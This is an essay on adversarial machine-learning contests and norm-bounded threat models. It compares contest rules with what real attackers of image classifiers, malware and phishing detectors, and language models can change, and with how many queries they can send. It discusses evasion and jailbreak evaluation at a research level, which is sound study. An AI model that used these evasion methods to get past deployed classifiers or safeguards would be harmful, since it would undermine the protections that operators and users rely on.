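Six of these efforts, all on image classifiers, reward small changes to images: the two from 2017, the two from 2018 that went ahead, RobustBench and the white-box track of 2021. The unrestricted track of 2021 dropped the limit on the size of changes, but its scoring still favoured small ones. Contestants who modified malware could double the size of a file. GARD tested small changes as well as patches and poisoned training data.

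The cost of judging probably explains this pattern. Software can check whether an entry stays within a distance limit, and MLSEC used a sandbox to judge its entries, but the bird-or-bicycle contest had to pay people to do the judging.

Several of the image contests also gave attackers less access than this criticism implies, either hiding the models entirely or revealing only their output labels. A contest can therefore make fairly realistic assumptions about what attackers know even if its assumptions about what they change are unrealistic.

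### The limit is older than the contests

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used the norm limit in 2014, three years before the first of these contests. They intended it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that solutions would carry over to other problems, according to a paper Goodfellow co-wrote with Gilmer and others.

Most of the early growth also came too soon for contests to have caused it. Brendel and colleagues used Google Scholar to count papers on adversarial examples and found 11 in 2014, 64 in 2015, 167 in 2016 and 612 in 2017. These papers increased 55-fold, while papers on deep neural networks increased ninefold. The MIT group opened its MNIST challenge in June 2017 and the NIPS contest closed in October, so researchers had no contest results to build on for most of the period. The contests' announcements may have prompted some of the 612 papers from 2017,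 but they cannot have prompted the 242 papers from the three earlier years.

The evidence for later years is thinner. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) reports that publications grew almost exponentially from late 2013 to 2023, and that only a tiny share concerned real systems. Publications grew steeply both before and after 2017, which does not suggest that contests caused the growth. Neither count separates norm-bounded papers from the rest, so their share could have risen or fallen undetected.

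*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the 1,549 papers that four leading computer security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. Only 88 of them, less than 6%, concerned adversarial machine learning, and 78 of those considered only deep learning. The topic is therefore unlikely to have crowded out much other security research at these conferences. The count excluded machine learning conferences, where much of the work on images appears.

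Gilmer and colleagues do support a version of the second step, taking the number of papers that use the norm limit as a sign that measurable rules attract follow-up research. But a researcher can adopt a measurable rule without entering a contest. The clearest effects of contests themselves are narrower. One 2021 team chose norm-bounded attacks because those attacks scored better, and researchers still test transfer attacks on the 1,000 images from the 2017 contest.

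### What real attackers change

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they are free to change, then looked for a real product or service that someone would want to attack under each set of rules.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes nobody can detect | None found |
| A given input with any changes that preserve its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
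| Any input that looks or sounds normal | A disguise that has to get past a face scanner and a guard |
| Any input that carries the attacker's content | Spam, malware |
| Any input at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The first row comes closest to the norm limit, and they found no compelling example for it. In many of the cases, an attacker would benefit from being discreet but could still succeed without it. For example, people watching a pirated boxing match will put up with a cropped picture.

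They also examined the motivating examples in papers on defences. An attacker could put stickers designed to fool a self-driving car on a stop sign, but this takes expertise and may fail. Knocking the sign over takes no expertise, and self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. Another example, also used by the organizers of the Adversarial Vision Challenge, was a cheque altered so that a machine reads a larger amount. Bank staff who compare the photograph of the cheque with the payment will reverse it, so a traditional forgery may work better.

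Gilmer and colleagues showed what a per-pixel limit leaves out by attacking an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had built to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. They left the digit alone and let the attacker set background pixels, those more than two steps from a bright stroke, to any value. Accuracy fell to 0%, although the digits were still legible. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused errors, after a median of six queries and with no knowledge of the network.

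An attacker can even leave inputs unaltered and wait for the model to make a mistake, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Adversarial training often makes this easier because it lowers accuracy on unaltered images. By RobustBench's figures, an attacker submitting random CIFAR-10 images would need about eight tries on average to find one that the adversarially trained 2018 network of Mądry and colleagues misclassifies, compared with about 19 for a normally trained network.

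Goodfellow, who had helped organize the 2017 contest, disagreed with his co-authors about this. He argued that the number of possible errors matters less than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and transfer them to other models. Researchers should therefore decide how much ordinary accuracy to give up by estimating how often attackers will be present. If attackers send a share *q* of the inputs, a model's overall accuracy is (1 − *q*)*C* + *qR*, where *C* is its accuracy on unaltered inputs and *R* its accuracy under attack. A robust model *r* beats an undefended model *u* when *q* is greater than

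$$q^* = \frac{C_u - C_r}{(C_u - C_r) + (R_r - R_u)}$$

One defence that Gilmer and colleagues discuss was worth using only if attackers sent at least 7.1% of the images. By RobustBench's figures for CIFAR-10, that threshold was 15% for the 2018 network and is 1.5% for the 2024 record holder. It rises to about 7% if the 2024 model is compared with an ordinary classifier that is 99% accurate. Work on the norm-bounded problem has therefore made robust models worth using at much lower rates of attack, at least when attackers keep to the limit. The calculation also counts every error equally, though an error that an attacker chose will often do more harm.

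### Evidence from real systems

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples or gradient computations. They then obtained data from a security company's phishing detector. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages and passed them to human analysts. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, attackers had used tricks known for decades.

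This evidence does not fully support the claim in the paper's title. A phisher who used gradients successfully would have made the detector confident that the page was harmless, so the page would not have been among those the detector was uncertain about. An incident database also misses attacks that nobody notices. Apruzzese and colleagues closed their talk by conceding, "We cannot prove it (yet)." *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion, repeats the claim that no real attacker is known to have used gradients, but it offers no evidence beyond that of Apruzzese and colleagues.

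Real systems also differ from the single models that contests put up as targets. Facebook's spam filter has several layers that each mix machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block attacks at scale, including repeated queries meant to learn about the filter, and the attacker does not get an immediate answer. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found that attacks on commercial cloud services worked less well than research papers had suggested. Earlier studies had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries.

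Even contests that count queries don't fully measure how hard an attack is. In MLSEC's 2021 phishing track, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing, and the ranking ignored how long they worked. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramer, 2023) adds that a query flagged as malicious is worse for the attacker than one that isn't, because it triggers further security checks.

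A gradient attack may be a useful stand-in for an attacker who never computes a gradient. Such an attacker could change a file at random, keep whichever change works best and repeat. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues that this is much the same as a gradient attack, except that a gradient attacker uses gradients to choose which changes to try. The paper assumes this similarity without testing it. If it holds, a defender can learn from gradient attacks even if no criminal uses them, provided the attacks are allowed to change the same things a criminal could.

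### What practitioners report

Interviews and surveys of people who build AI systems suggest that attacks on models are uncommon, or that few people notice them. One respondent in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), which drew on interviews with 28 organizations, said that the subject "looks futuristic". *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), also an interview study, found evidence of semi-automated fraud against machine learning systems.

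*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners. About 17% had seen somebody get around an AI system, but only five described an attack on machine learning itself, two of them poisoning and three evasion. In one evasion case, job seekers gamed a recruitment system. The other two involved self-driving cars, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose.

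Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues ran a larger survey for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), asking 271 practitioners what outsiders can do with their systems. They compared the answers with the number of queries that published black-box evasion attacks need.

| Queries an outsider can send | Share of respondents | Attack papers that need this many |
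|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | none |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | none |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | none |
| No answer | 19.1% | |

Most of the attacks need between 100 and 1,000 queries, but few companies set a limit in that range. They tend to allow either almost no queries or an unlimited number. About 24% of respondents would allow 1,000 queries per image, as the Adversarial Vision Challenge did.

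White-box evasion, in which an outsider has the model and can send it inputs, was possible for only 4.1% of respondents' systems, while black-box evasion was possible for 34.6%. Another 7.4% of respondents let outsiders send inputs without seeing the results, as the 2017 NIPS contest did with its attackers. By this measure, the contest's rules were more realistic than RobustBench's.

These figures probably understate what attackers know, because they cover outsiders but not employees or clients, and because almost half of the respondents said they adapt models from third parties. If such a model is public, an attacker can download it and build transfer attacks on it. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research is often too generous to attackers, but also that all six kinds of attack they studied are possible in practice. The survey measured access and did not examine whether attackers keep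 their changes small.

### The case for a minimal test

The usual defence of the norm limit is that passing the test is necessary for real robustness, though not sufficient. Let *B*(*x*) be the images within the limit around *x*, and *A*(*x*) the images that a real attacker could submit. Let *c*(*x′*) be 1 if the model classifies *x′* correctly and 0 if not. If *B*(*x*) lies inside *A*(*x*), then

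$$\min_{x' \in A(x)} c(x') \;\le\; \min_{x' \in B(x)} c(x')$$

A model's accuracy under the norm limit is then an upper bound on its accuracy against the real attacker, though the real figure can be far lower. On MNIST, accuracy was 88% under the limit in the public challenge and 0% once attackers could redraw the background.

The argument depends on *B* lying inside *A*, which is not always true. Someone who puts a patch on a road sign usually cannot set every pixel in the camera's image to a chosen value, so a car that fails against small digital changes may still resist anything that person can do. A malware author cannot shift each byte by a small amount without breaking the program. A change within the limit can also alter the image's true class, as sometimes happened in the human check of the record CIFAR-10 network. The argument works best when the attacker can edit an image file directly,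 for example to get a banned photograph past an upload filter.

Solutions have generalized less well than hoped. Gilmer and colleagues observe that the best defences essentially train on the metric itself and do not seem to carry over to other threat models. Later evidence is more mixed. Adversarial training improves average performance under common image corruptions but worsens it under some, such as fog.

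Testing models on slightly altered images also has uses outside security. Small changes to a picture hardly affect people's accuracy but can push a network's below chance, and Carlini and colleagues regard this gap as a measure of progress in machine learning that ordinary accuracy misses. Gilmer and colleagues suggest presenting the work as a contribution to machine learning, with no claim about security. A contest with a norm limit does not need a realistic attacker if that is its purpose. The organizers of the Adversarial Vision Challenge had claimed that it served both security and machine learning.

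### What carried over to later problems

Some of what researchers learned under the norm limit also applies without it. The most valuable lesson is probably that a defence should be tested with attacks designed against it. Athalye and colleagues showed why in 2018. Both the evasive trojan track of 2022 and the language-model contests allowed such attacks.

Attack tools have carried over less reliably. Square Attack helped win a face recognition contest, and trigger inversion relies on gradients, but the malware Kaspersky produced with a gradient-based method failed against most of MLSEC's detectors.

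Language models are even harder to attack with gradient methods developed for images. Rando and colleagues explain in a 2025 position paper that text changes in discrete steps, so gradients are a poor guide, and that an attacker has no obvious loss to maximize. They also note that people found better attacks than software did. OpenAI's GPT-Red has since narrowed that gap, but it learned to write attacks and does not derive from the image methods.

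The paper's larger argument is almost the opposite of the charge against contests. It argues that attacks on images were easier to study because researchers could say exactly what counted as an attack and whether it had worked. For language models, nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer, and limiting how much an attacker may change the input makes no sense when the model should never give such an answer to any prompt. If any harmful output counted, a prompt asking the model to repeat a harmful sentence would be a successful attack. Researchers often use another language model as the judge, but many such judges count every answer that is not a refusal as harmful. A defence that filters answers much as the judge does can get a nearly perfect score without being safe. Companies also change their models without notice, so others cannot repeat the tests.

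Rando and colleagues want more small, well-defined problems like the norm-bounded one, alongside work that demonstrates real vulnerabilities. They argue that researchers who cannot solve a carefully limited problem have little hope of solving a vaguer one. This is their reply to the view that the field has finally moved from toy problems to real ones, which were bound to be harder. Their paper was published in 2026 under a blunter title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

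Contests on language models have avoided part of this difficulty by setting goals that a program can check, and Rando and colleagues agree that the goal of a prompt injection is often clear. But the attacker can still use any text, which makes a low success rate hard to interpret.

### What would show that contests displaced other work

The evidence so far supports a weaker claim than the critics make. Image contests adopted a limit that researchers were already using, and their code, images and rankings made it easier to keep using. Whether this harmed the field depends on what researchers would otherwise have done, which nobody appears to have measured.

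Sorting papers by threat model and date would be one way to test whether contests steered the field. If they did, the share of papers using norm-bounded threat models should have risen after mid-2017 by more than the earlier trend predicts. The rise should be largest for settings that a contest made popular, such as transfer attacks that change each pixel by at most 16 intensity levels.

Tracking individual researchers' publications would also help show whether work on small changes to inputs displaced other security research. Gilmer and colleagues note that this work had developed largely apart from older research on spam, malware and network intrusion. If most of the people who took it up came from deep learning, their papers added to security research and took little away from it. If many malware and spam specialists switched to image perturbations after 2017, that would be evidence of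 displacement.

Malware is a useful comparison because its main contest started in 2019 with no norm limit and soon began counting queries. If contests steer research, papers on malware evasion should have shifted after 2019 towards altered files that still run and attacks that need few queries, and they should have shifted faster than papers on similar problems without a contest.
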